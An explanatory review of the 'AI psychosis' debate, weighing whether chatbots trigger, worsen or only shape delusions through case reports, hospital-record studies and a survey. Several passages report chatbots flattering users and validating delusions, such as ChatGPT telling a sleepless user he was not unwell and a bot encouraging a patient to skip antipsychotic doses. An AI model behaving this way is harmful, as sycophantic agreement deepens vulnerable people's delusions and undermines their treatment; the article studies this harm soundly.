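# Do chatbots cause delusions or amplify existing vulnerability? The AI psychosis debate

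## What exactly is in dispute, and how did the dispute begin?

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The label spread in 2025, when newspapers and magazines described people who had come to believe, after weeks of conversation, that a chatbot was conscious, loved them or had revealed hidden truths. Psychiatrists have since argued over what the chatbot contributes in such cases. It might make a healthy person delusional, worsen an illness that was already present or developing, or only influence the form that illness takes.

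Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) summarises the American diagnostic manual as requiring at least one of delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, drugs and dementia can all cause psychosis.

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with fixed conviction against the evidence and that the person's culture does not share. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that the usual criteria do not cleanly separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy thinking. The cultural criterion is also becoming harder to apply to one of the most common beliefs about chatbots, that they are conscious. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, cite a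 July 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults said that AI systems are already conscious. This belief may be wrong, but it is a poor sign of illness on its own.

Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and mood with little sleep, typical of bipolar disorder. Thoughts race, self-esteem rises, and delusions sometimes follow. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard thinks some of the reported chatbot delusions may be psychotic mania. In *Chatbots and delusions* (2025), he suggests that chatbots could contribute to mania in a distinct way, because users lose sleep and the conversation keeps pace with their racing thoughts.

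The clinical terms "first episode" and "new-onset" are easy to misread. A first episode is the first time clinicians recognise a person as psychotic, though the person may have had milder symptoms for months. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which searched hospital records, counted an episode as the first if the chatbot use came up during the patient's first psychiatric presentation for psychotic symptoms. A new-onset case is one in a person with no earlier psychosis or mania on record, though an earlier episode may be missing from the records.

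### Stress and predisposition

Most of the debate relies on a model that Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed in 1977. In this model, everyone has some vulnerability to psychosis, which may come from genes, early brain development, childhood trauma or habits of thought. People become ill when stress exceeds the threshold set by their vulnerability. A very vulnerable person may become psychotic after modest stress, while someone with little vulnerability may go through a bereavement and a month of poor sleep without losing touch with reality. Later versions added that prolonged stress can itself lower the threshold.

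Hudon and Stip treat the chatbot as a new kind of stressor. It is available all night, so users can lose sleep, and it can replace friends who would have contradicted a strange idea. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also lists sleep disturbance and social withdrawal, along with a decline in executive function (the ability to plan and check oneself).

On this model, if late-night conversations with a chatbot supplied the last of the stress that tipped a predisposed person over the threshold, the conversations and the predisposition were both causes of the episode. Hudon and Stip likewise write of chatbots shaping the "onset" of psychosis as well as its structure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as one in which chatbots may influence the nature and progression of psychotic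 experiences "rather than initiating them", a stronger conclusion than the model requires.

The model also has a weakness in this debate. Once someone has become psychotic, it is always possible to conclude that they must have been vulnerable all along. By that reasoning, the claim that chatbots harm only vulnerable people could never be shown to be false. Researchers can test it only if they define vulnerability beforehand (earlier illness, family history, early symptoms, drug use) and then check whether the people affected had it.

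### Three claims

People who argue about AI psychosis are often defending different claims. The trigger claim is that chatbots set off psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The worsening claim is that chatbots make psychosis worse, or bring it on sooner, in people already at risk. The content claim is that chatbots supply only the topic of the delusions, and that the same people would have become ill at about the same time without them, with delusions about something else.

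Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, illustrates the content claim with an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026). One of his patients with bipolar disorder takes many showers when a manic episode begins. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it. Heavy chatbot use could also be an early sign, since people sliding into psychosis may talk to chatbots more and tell them about their delusions. Sarma takes the worsening claim seriously too. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, but adds that nobody knows for sure.

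The trigger claim and the worsening claim are hard to tell apart when a chatbot hastens an illness that would have developed anyway. Suppose a man would have developed schizophrenia at 26 but develops it at 24, after months of heavy chatbot use. For those two years, he looks the same as someone whose illness was caused by the chatbot. Only a study that followed many people for years could show the difference, because if chatbots only make illness start earlier, a rise in cases now should be followed by fewer cases than expected later.

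Historical evidence supports the content claim. In 1810 John Haslam described James Tilly Matthews, who believed an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. In 1919 Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed their thoughts and movements on "influencing machines" built from the most advanced technology of the day. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) brings together later evidence. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 show a significant rise in delusions of influence and control after people had radio and television, and American records from 1913 to 1999 show a similar trend. At a US outpatient programme between 2016 and 2024, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had technological ones, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year. Some patients elsewhere had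 delusions about the internet without ever having used it, so the idea came from the wider culture rather than their own use.

This record is weaker evidence against the other two claims than it looks. The researchers counted what delusions were about, and the share of patients with delusions about radio could rise whether or not radio was making more people ill. The review also includes a 2011 series of three lonely patients with little experience of technology and no psychiatric history who developed internet-related psychosis.

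Chatbots also differ from television because they talk back. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says in Harvard's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he can convincingly tell a patient the television is not talking to them, since it is a one-way medium. Au Yeung and colleagues accept that delusions about technology are old, but think it is arguably new for a machine to help elaborate a delusion turn by turn. Nielsen and Osler see less that is new. They borrow the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience and its content, in which a person can remember, imagine or hallucinate the same white mouse. Chatbot delusions have new content, they argue, but their forms (messianic, grandiose, persecutory, romantic) occur in many psychotic disorders. They are probably right about the forms, but a new cause can still produce a familiar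 kind of delusion, so their argument counts more against a new diagnosis than against the claim that chatbots can trigger delusions.

### Four roles for a chatbot

Software engineer Matthew Flathers, Torous and Spencer Roux, who has lived experience of schizophrenia, tried to sort the cases by which of four roles the chatbot plays. Their typology came from the digital psychiatry group at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026.

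As a catalyst, the chatbot brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. This role comes closest to the trigger claim, but Torous describes it in two ways in the Harvard interview. He first says the person has no history of psychotic illness, and later that the person was not likely to develop it. Only the later description matches the trigger claim, because the first also covers the man who fell ill at 24 instead of 26.

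The worsening claim is that the chatbot acts as an amplifier, making existing symptoms worse. Torous imagines a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and they start seeing fewer people.

A chatbot can be the object of a delusion, meaning what the delusion is about. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. In this example of the content claim, the schizophrenia would probably develop even without the chatbot.

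The co-author role does not fit neatly under any of the three claims. It covers cases in which the chatbot helps to build a harmful story over many exchanges. For example, a chatbot's replies encouraged a young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. In this role the chatbot helps a delusion grow rather than just supplying its theme, but the person might have become ill anyway. The roles can also overlap, since a chatbot can be the object of a delusion and amplify it too.

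Torous would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst in a case, rather than whether the case is AI psychosis. He says catalyst cases are "very rare", based on what he and his colleagues see in emergency departments and clinics, where the wave of patients he expected from the news never came.

### From a guess to a public argument

In August 2023, nine months after the launch of ChatGPT, Østergaard asked in the title of a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions "in individuals prone to psychosis". His question was only about these people. He had tried the chatbots himself and had a gut feeling that they could be risky for them. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre quotes two of his reasons in Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025): the exchange is so realistic that one easily imagines a person at the other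 end, and the hidden workings of the software leave "ample room for speculation" and paranoia. Østergaard also thought that the conflict between knowing that a chatbot is a machine and feeling that it is alive might feed a delusion. Nobody had yet verified a real case. The editorial's examples, as Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, were imaginary. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot; in another, a user believes that he and ChatGPT have devised a plan to save the planet.

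Few people read Østergaard's 2023 editorial for almost two years. In May 2025, *Rolling Stone* described people whose partners had fallen into spiritual fantasies with ChatGPT, and *Futurism* and *The New York Times* followed with their own accounts. The editorial's monthly views rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. Around the same time, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that critics found excessively flattering. Users, relatives and journalists had also been writing to Østergaard about episodes that resembled the ones he had invented.

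Østergaard's second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (2025), named sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, as a likely cause. It also proposed three lines of research. Clinicians would examine patients properly and, with their consent, write up their cases. Researchers would interview people who had been through such delusions, to learn what the experience was like and form hypotheses about how it works. They would also run experiments measuring volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity during conversations with chatbots, including ones that agree more or less readily. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard says he is "quite certain" of a causal link but calls his personal opinion uninteresting until someone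 tests it.

All three lines are sensible, but none of them would show how many people fall ill who would otherwise have stayed well. To find that out, researchers would need to record vulnerability and chatbot use in a large group of people before any of them becomes psychotic. Hudon and Stip suggest a study of this kind to test whether hours of use, or use at night, matter more in people with a history of trauma or poor sleep.

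Østergaard's hypothesis concerned people prone to psychosis, and in his editorial on mania he counted as vulnerable those with a mental illness or a family history of severe mental illness. Headlines about "ChatGPT psychosis", meanwhile, suggested that anyone might be at risk. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2025) collected the press cases and judged it unclear whether chatbots can produce psychosis in people with no prior vulnerability. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist, takes a middle view in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, saying that AI can trigger the downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

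### The argument over the name

The most common objection to the term "AI psychosis" is that it assumes AI causes the psychosis. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" for that reason. Au Yeung and colleagues now prefer that term too, although some of them had earlier used "AI psychosis" and defined it to include any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use. Nielsen and Osler criticized that definition. Under it, a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after using a chatbot has AI psychosis, even without losing contact with reality.

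Other critics object to the word "psychosis". The reported cases mostly show delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered thought, so "AI-associated delusions" might be more accurate. Nielsen and Osler also worry that a category based on what a delusion is about would group together conditions that may need different treatment. A belief that the neighbours are spying, for example, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease. Existing diagnoses may be enough, since the international diagnostic manual already has a category for acute, short-lived psychosis and clinicians routinely note what triggered an episode. Torous objects that the label is now applied to any case involving AI, which makes it harder to identify the people whom a chatbot may actually have made ill.

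The case for keeping a name, which Au Yeung and colleagues set out alongside the objections, is mainly that a name changes what people do. Doctors who know the term may ask a newly psychotic patient about chatbots, as they already ask about drugs. Agreed criteria would let researchers count cases and let regulators log harms as they log the side effects of medicines. Au Yeung and colleagues cite gaming disorder as a precedent, because official recognition raised awareness of problematic gaming. Public alarm has also had effects. In December 2025, US attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" output. Most of these benefits depend on an agreed definition rather than on particular wording, so the more cautious "AI-associated psychosis" looks like the better term for clinical use. The popular term, "AI psychosis", is probably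 too well known to disappear, and it does little harm if it means only that the psychosis began during or after chatbot use.

### Why counting vulnerable patients does not settle it

It is tempting to settle the dispute by looking at who the patients are. If most of them were vulnerable beforehand, surely chatbots are dangerous only to the vulnerable. An example with invented numbers shows why this does not follow. Suppose that 2% of people are at high risk of psychosis, with 1,000 onsets a year per 100,000, and that everyone else is at low risk, with 10 per 100,000. Suppose also that heavy chatbot use doubles both rates. If a population of 100,000 all became heavy users, the yearly onsets would change like this:

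| Group (invented figures) | People | Onsets without heavy use | Onsets with heavy use | Added cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Low risk | 98,000 | 9.8 | 19.6 | 9.8 |

Heavy chatbot use doubled the risk for everyone, and about 10 of the 30 extra cases came from the low-risk group. A psychiatrist could easily miss this and conclude that the rest of the population is safe, because about two thirds of the patients are vulnerable people. But vulnerable people made up the same two thirds before anyone used a chatbot. If heavy use had affected only the high-risk group, their share would have been 80%. The proportion is therefore informative only if we know what it would have been without chatbots.

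Heavy use adds one case a year for every 100 high-risk people, but only one for every 10,000 low-risk people. Catalyst cases can therefore be very rare, as Torous believes, even if the trigger claim is true. Half of the 19.6 low-risk patients would have become psychotic that year without heavy chatbot use. None of the 19.6 has a psychiatric history, all have used chatbots heavily for months, and a psychiatrist who examined them could not tell which ones would have become psychotic anyway.

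## What do individual cases show about people with no earlier illness?

In 2025, newspapers described several people with no psychiatric history who became delusional after long conversations with a chatbot. If the reports were accurate, some of these people might have stayed well without the chatbot. Their stories are stronger evidence that chatbots trigger delusions if someone had carefully checked their health beforehand.

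### What the press investigations established

*The New York Times* reported the best-known case, that of Allan Brooks. *AI driven psychosis* (2025) recounts that Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness. After more than 300 hours of conversation with a chatbot, he believed he had discovered a mathematical formula that could power a levitation beam and a force-field vest. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues retell the story of a tech worker, also with no psychiatric history, who came to believe over twelve weeks that he had created a sentient AI and had to protect it.

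Jacob Irwin, whose case *The Wall Street Journal* investigated, was hospitalized, and doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. According to Futurism, he had told ChatGPT that he wasn't eating or sleeping and asked whether he was unwell. The reply began, "No. Not by any clinical standard." Irwin later sued, and Good Morning America reports that his lawsuit alleges an average of 730 messages a day.

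Reporters often read the conversations themselves, so there is little doubt about what the chatbots wrote. BBC journalists saw chat logs for a 2026 investigation, republished by Hiru News, in which the chatbot suggested to users that they were under surveillance and then embellished the idea.

The medical histories are much weaker. "No history of mental illness" in a newspaper often means only that nobody had diagnosed the person with one. Reporters cannot order a drug test or a physical examination, and friends may miss early symptoms. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man whose friends knew he was excited about an AI project but had no idea how absorbed in it he was. A longer profile can also add missing background. "Jim", a user of the chatbot Grok whom the Pulitzer Center profiled, had led a chaotic life but had never had psychosis or mania. A short news item could truthfully have said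 he had no history of psychosis without mentioning his chaotic life.

The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, had collected 414 cases from 31 countries by spring 2026. Etienne Brisson founded it after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and started cutting off relatives. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, Brisson thought that evidence of harm would be the best way to force regulation. The collection shows that such experiences extend beyond a few newspaper stories and a single country. But most people who contact the project already blame a chatbot, and their reports are not psychiatric assessments. Journalists also select cases. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed press reports of psychiatric harm from AI and found that they concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people.

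### Keith Sakata's patients

In 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, described 12 patients who had entered hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after using chatbots obsessively. Many had risk factors such as mental illness, drug use, pregnancy or an infection. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse*, he says that AI isn't causing psychosis, because "people come in with vulnerabilities", but that it makes episodes start faster and become more severe.

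These patients fit the worsening claim, but they are poor evidence against the trigger claim. "Many" does not mean all, and vulnerable people would make up most psychiatric inpatients even if chatbots raised everyone's risk. Sakata also compares chatbots with cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. Cigarettes still cause lung cancer in some people who would never otherwise have had it, so if chatbots work the same way, they cause some cases of psychosis.

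### Three patients with no earlier psychosis

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She did have depression, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. Her mother had an anxiety disorder and her grandfather had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

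Ms. A understood how language models work but had never used a chatbot. She first tried GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she asked it whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

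Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and gave her antipsychotics. The delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which she named Alfred. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital and left three days later, back on an antipsychotic and without persistent delusions.

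When doctors suspect that a drug caused a reaction, they check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient takes it again. Ms. A's illness followed this pattern with her chatbot use, but too many other things changed at the same time to single out the chatbot as the cause. Before both episodes, she was short of sleep and taking a stimulant and an antidepressant. Before the second, she had also stopped her antipsychotic.

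By the time she relapsed, ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues note that her delusions returned largely without its encouragement. Flattering replies were therefore probably not necessary for the relapse. The first episode is stronger evidence of a chatbot's influence, since the logs show ChatGPT helping to build the delusion. But she had lost sleep before she sent the first message, and the idea that her brother had left something for her to find seems to have been her own.

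Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describe a patient whose illness has fewer competing explanations. He was a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development, and gradually confided in it about deeply personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic, with delusions of grandeur and of reference (seeing special personal significance in ordinary events). He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT's replies consistently strengthened these beliefs.

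The student contacted several politicians, became increasingly erratic and agreed to enter a psychiatric ward. Doctors there found no drug use or physical illness. They gave him benzodiazepines (sedatives) against his will, and his mania and delusions faded gradually after he left. Seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Of these cases, the student's is the best evidence for the trigger claim, because he had none of Ms. A's diagnoses and took no stimulant. The timing could still be a coincidence. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, and so many students use ChatGPT that some will have a first manic episode during a period of heavy use. The developing mania may also have increased his use, since manic people talk more and sleep less. His recovery does not rule out bipolar disorder, because manic episodes usually end and people with the disorder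 can stay well for years between them.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who became manic after three months of conversation with a chatbot and thousands of messages, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of treatment. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. If they had not followed her up after the mania cleared, her illness might have looked like a single reaction to a chatbot.

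### Patients with another likely cause

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who also had no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. But a week before he came to hospital, he had taken about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours over six nights and talked at length with ChatGPT about his "spiritual awakening". He believed that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study it.

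ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but most of its replies were flattering. When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". He refused the antipsychotic olanzapine in the emergency department, partly because of the chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of his mania and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. If he had concealed his drug use, his case would have looked much like the student's.

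*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who had previously become psychotic after using cannabis and anabolic steroids, and whose tests suggested he was using both again. He was sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI, and he believed unseen forces were targeting him for this work. Caldwell and Ho think the AI use probably worsened his symptoms by reducing his sleep. They could not see whether he improved without AI, because he declined treatment and left the next day.

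The order of events is more informative in the case of a 19-year-old described in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026). He already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered a programme for first-episode psychosis. His doctors learned only later, while he was taking an antipsychotic with little benefit, that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. Its replies endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

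The doctors switched him to long-acting injections and agreed with him to limit his chatbot use. His delusions weakened over about three months. Because both changes happened together, nobody can say how much limiting his chatbot use helped, though his condition closely tracked how well he kept to the injections. His case offers little support for the trigger claim but fits the worsening claim well, because missed medication is a common reason for psychosis to persist.

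The table compares the six clinical cases.

| Patient | Earlier illness | Family history | Drugs, sleep and physical health | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders | Stimulant, antidepressant, little sleep | Relapsed after three months |
| Man, twenties (Østergaard) | None | None | No drug use or physical illness | Well after seven months |
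| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Anxiety and depressive symptoms | Mood disorder | Energy drinks, insomnia, probable viral illness | Became depressed; bipolar diagnosis |
| Man, thirties (Shah and Morrin) | None | None known | Several recreational drugs, almost no sleep | Recovered over several weeks |
| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Drug-induced psychosis, anxiety | Not reported | Cannabis, probable steroids, very little sleep | Left the next day |
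| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Social anxiety; already psychotic | Not reported | Skipped antipsychotic doses | Improved on injections |

At least four of the six had lost a great deal of sleep. That makes their cases harder to interpret, because lack of sleep can bring on mania and is also one of its first symptoms.

### Could they all have had a hidden vulnerability?

Sceptics can reply that anyone who becomes psychotic while using a chatbot must have had an unnoticed vulnerability. This is a reasonable suspicion about cases in newspaper stories. Pierre and colleagues list many things a reporter could miss, including mild mood or psychotic disorders, recent trauma, cannabis, caffeine and a family history of psychosis. Ms. A described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking", which would not appear in a list of diagnoses.

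No single case can refute the objection. Doctors can ask about the student's relatives and rule out drugs, but no test can show that he had no inherited risk. Doctors also can't find out whether he would have become manic at 30 if he had never used ChatGPT.

Almost anything can count as a vulnerability once someone has become ill. Pierre and colleagues' list includes a willingness to suspend disbelief, and few adults would have none of the traits on it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists "young adulthood" and "university setting" as baseline vulnerabilities. For a 56-year-old man with persecutory delusions, it lists "possible psychotic vulnerability/paranoid ideation", although paranoia is part of the illness that the vulnerability is supposed to explain. The same man had firmer risk factors, including harmful drinking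 and an earlier suicide attempt.

If vulnerability is defined this broadly, no patient could count as evidence against the objection. If sceptics named the relevant factors in advance, they could make a testable prediction, such as that heavy chatbot use does not raise the rate of psychosis among people with none of those factors. Case reports could not test this prediction because they do not measure rates.

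Chatbots could trigger illness even if every patient had a hidden vulnerability. Many people with an inherited risk of mania never become manic. If the student would have been one of them without those eight weeks of conversation, the chatbot triggered his illness. A cause need not act independently, so this is compatible with the suggestion, which Abesadze and colleagues attribute to one commentary, that AI amplifies existing vulnerabilities "rather than independently causing psychosis". Hidden vulnerability in every patient would undermine only the much stronger claim that chatbots could make anyone psychotic.

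### What a well-documented case can show

Doctors can sometimes establish a cause from one patient. *His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who began a health experiment after consulting ChatGPT and developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. Bromide is a known cause of psychosis that doctors can measure in the blood, but they have no comparable test for the effects of a conversation.

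A careful case report can still help with prevention. The student would have passed a screening questionnaire about past illness, family history and drug use, so a warning aimed only at people with those risk factors would have missed him, whether or not he had a vulnerability that nobody could detect.

Case reports are also better at showing how a chatbot affects treatment than whether it started the illness. The man who had taken psilocybin gave the chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing olanzapine, and his doctors could read that advice in the transcript. Complete logs can also help establish the order of events, such as whether a strange idea first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's.

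Longer follow-up would make the student's case more informative. A second manic episode without heavy chatbot use would suggest bipolar disorder, though ChatGPT might still have brought on the first. Many years without another episode, including through other periods of stress and poor sleep, would weaken the argument that he was about to fall ill anyway.

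## How common is it, and who is affected?

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville were seeing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). To find out how many there were, Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They classed 28 of them (0.013%) as having AI psychosis. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in a first episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 (64%) and to have been the catalyst in only three.

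### How the Vanderbilt raters decided

The researchers searched the notes for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes, discarded accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups. Seventeen had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The last 28 had used a chatbot in a way that made their psychosis worse, which was the study's definition of AI psychosis. The raters agreed 86% of the time, and a third researcher decided the cases where they disagreed.

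Under this definition, raters counted a patient only if they concluded from a clinician's notes that the chatbot had done harm, so the 28 cases are judgments about cause rather than independent evidence of it.

The raters also classified the 28 cases using the four roles in Flathers's typology. They found 18 amplifiers, three catalysts, six cases in which the chatbot was the object of the delusion, no co-authors, and one case that fitted no role. But they were working from doctors' appointment notes, which rarely show what the patient and the chatbot each contributed to a delusion. Someone reading the chat logs might have found several co-authors.

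A chatbot can amplify existing symptoms in someone having a first episode, because a first episode can follow months of unrecognised symptoms. For example, a student might suspect for three months that strangers are watching her, then ask a chatbot about it, become certain and end up in hospital. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 were in a first episode and 18 had existing symptoms that the chatbot amplified, so at least seven must have been in both groups.

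A first episode of psychosis was usually not the patient's first mental illness. Sixteen of the 28 patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. A chatbot counts as a catalyst only if the person was previously healthy. If it triggered a first psychosis in a man with treated depression, the case would not strictly qualify. Few of these patients could have met that requirement, so the low number of catalysts is weak evidence that chatbots rarely trigger psychosis.

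First episodes were much more common in the AI psychosis group (61%) than among the harmless users (18%) or the patients who had delusions about AI without recorded use (29%). Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If she is right, people turn to chatbots because of their first symptoms, and the chatbots then make things worse. Another possible explanation is that clinicians look harder for a trigger when a patient first becomes psychotic, while harmless use, such as asking for recipes, gets recorded in the notes of patients they have treated for years. Age could explain some of the difference from the patients without recorded use, who were about nine years older than the AI psychosis group. It is unlikely to explain much of the difference from the harmless users, who were about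 the same age as that group.

### Did GPT-4o cause a surge?

OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model that became notorious for flattery, in May 2024. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after that date. The period after the release made up about 57% of the search window, so it would have included about 16 cases if they had been spread evenly. The daily rate of recorded cases was about 4.5 times as high after the release as before it.

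Either a flattering model or growing use could explain the increase. ChatGPT launched the day before the search window opened, and hundreds of millions of people were using it well before the window closed. The same pattern would appear if 4.5 times as many patients used chatbots in the later period, even if GPT-4o were no more harmful than earlier models. Clinicians also had more reason to ask about chatbots once newspapers began covering the subject in 2025.

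The records are also vague about which model people used. Only 15 of the 28 mention ChatGPT, so at least nine of the 24 later cases involved another product or an unrecorded one. A better test would compare harmful and harmless mentions month by month, since growing use and awareness should raise both. If harmful mentions rose faster while GPT-4o was in use and fell back when people moved to a less sycophantic model, the evidence against GPT-4o would be much stronger.

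### What Danish records add, and what notes leave out

Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus, Sidse Godske Olsen and Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen, looked for a wider range of harms. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). The notes of 126 patients contained one of these words. The researchers judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 of them. Eleven of the 38 had worsened delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

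Eleven patients in 54,000 is 0.02%, which is close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Both figures depend on how often staff write about chatbots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In Denmark, staff had mentioned chatbots in the notes of about one patient in 430. Far more patients must have used one, but staff did not routinely ask. The search also left out other chatbots' brand names, and neither study could find people who became delusional but never saw a psychiatrist.

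Østergaard therefore calls the recorded cases the "tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thinks that greater awareness among staff explains part of the increase in such notes over time. Many cases probably did go unrecorded, but they would include people whose delusions merely coincided with chatbot use, so a fuller count would not necessarily reveal more people harmed by chatbots.

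Neither study compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots. Bergson and colleagues had two comparison groups, but everyone in them was also psychotic. Without knowing how often psychosis develops or worsens in non-users, nobody can work out from these records how much chatbots add to the risk. Østergaard says researchers now know enough to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable as advice to be careful, but 11 patients' notes cannot support a claim about how often such people come to harm.

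### Who uses chatbots most?

If people at risk of psychosis use chatbots more than others do, heavy use will be linked to psychosis even if chatbots are harmless. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025. Participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they found them. Of the 952 people in the analysis, 28% scored high enough to count as at elevated risk. The questionnaire is only a screening tool, and most people with high scores will never become psychotic.

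People at elevated risk were about as likely as those at low risk to have ever used a chatbot (90% against 88%). Among users, however, 22.0% of those at elevated risk (53 of 241) used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of those at low risk (60 of 604), an odds ratio of 2.56. Sessions were not significantly longer in the elevated-risk group. People at elevated risk were also more likely to regard the chatbot as a therapist (46% against 22%) or a friend (51% against 29%).

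More worryingly, a quarter of users at elevated risk agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of users at low risk. But Buck and Maheux acknowledge that the questionnaires on psychosis risk and on paranoid ideas involving AI partly measure the same thing. Someone who already feels watched is likely to score highly on both.

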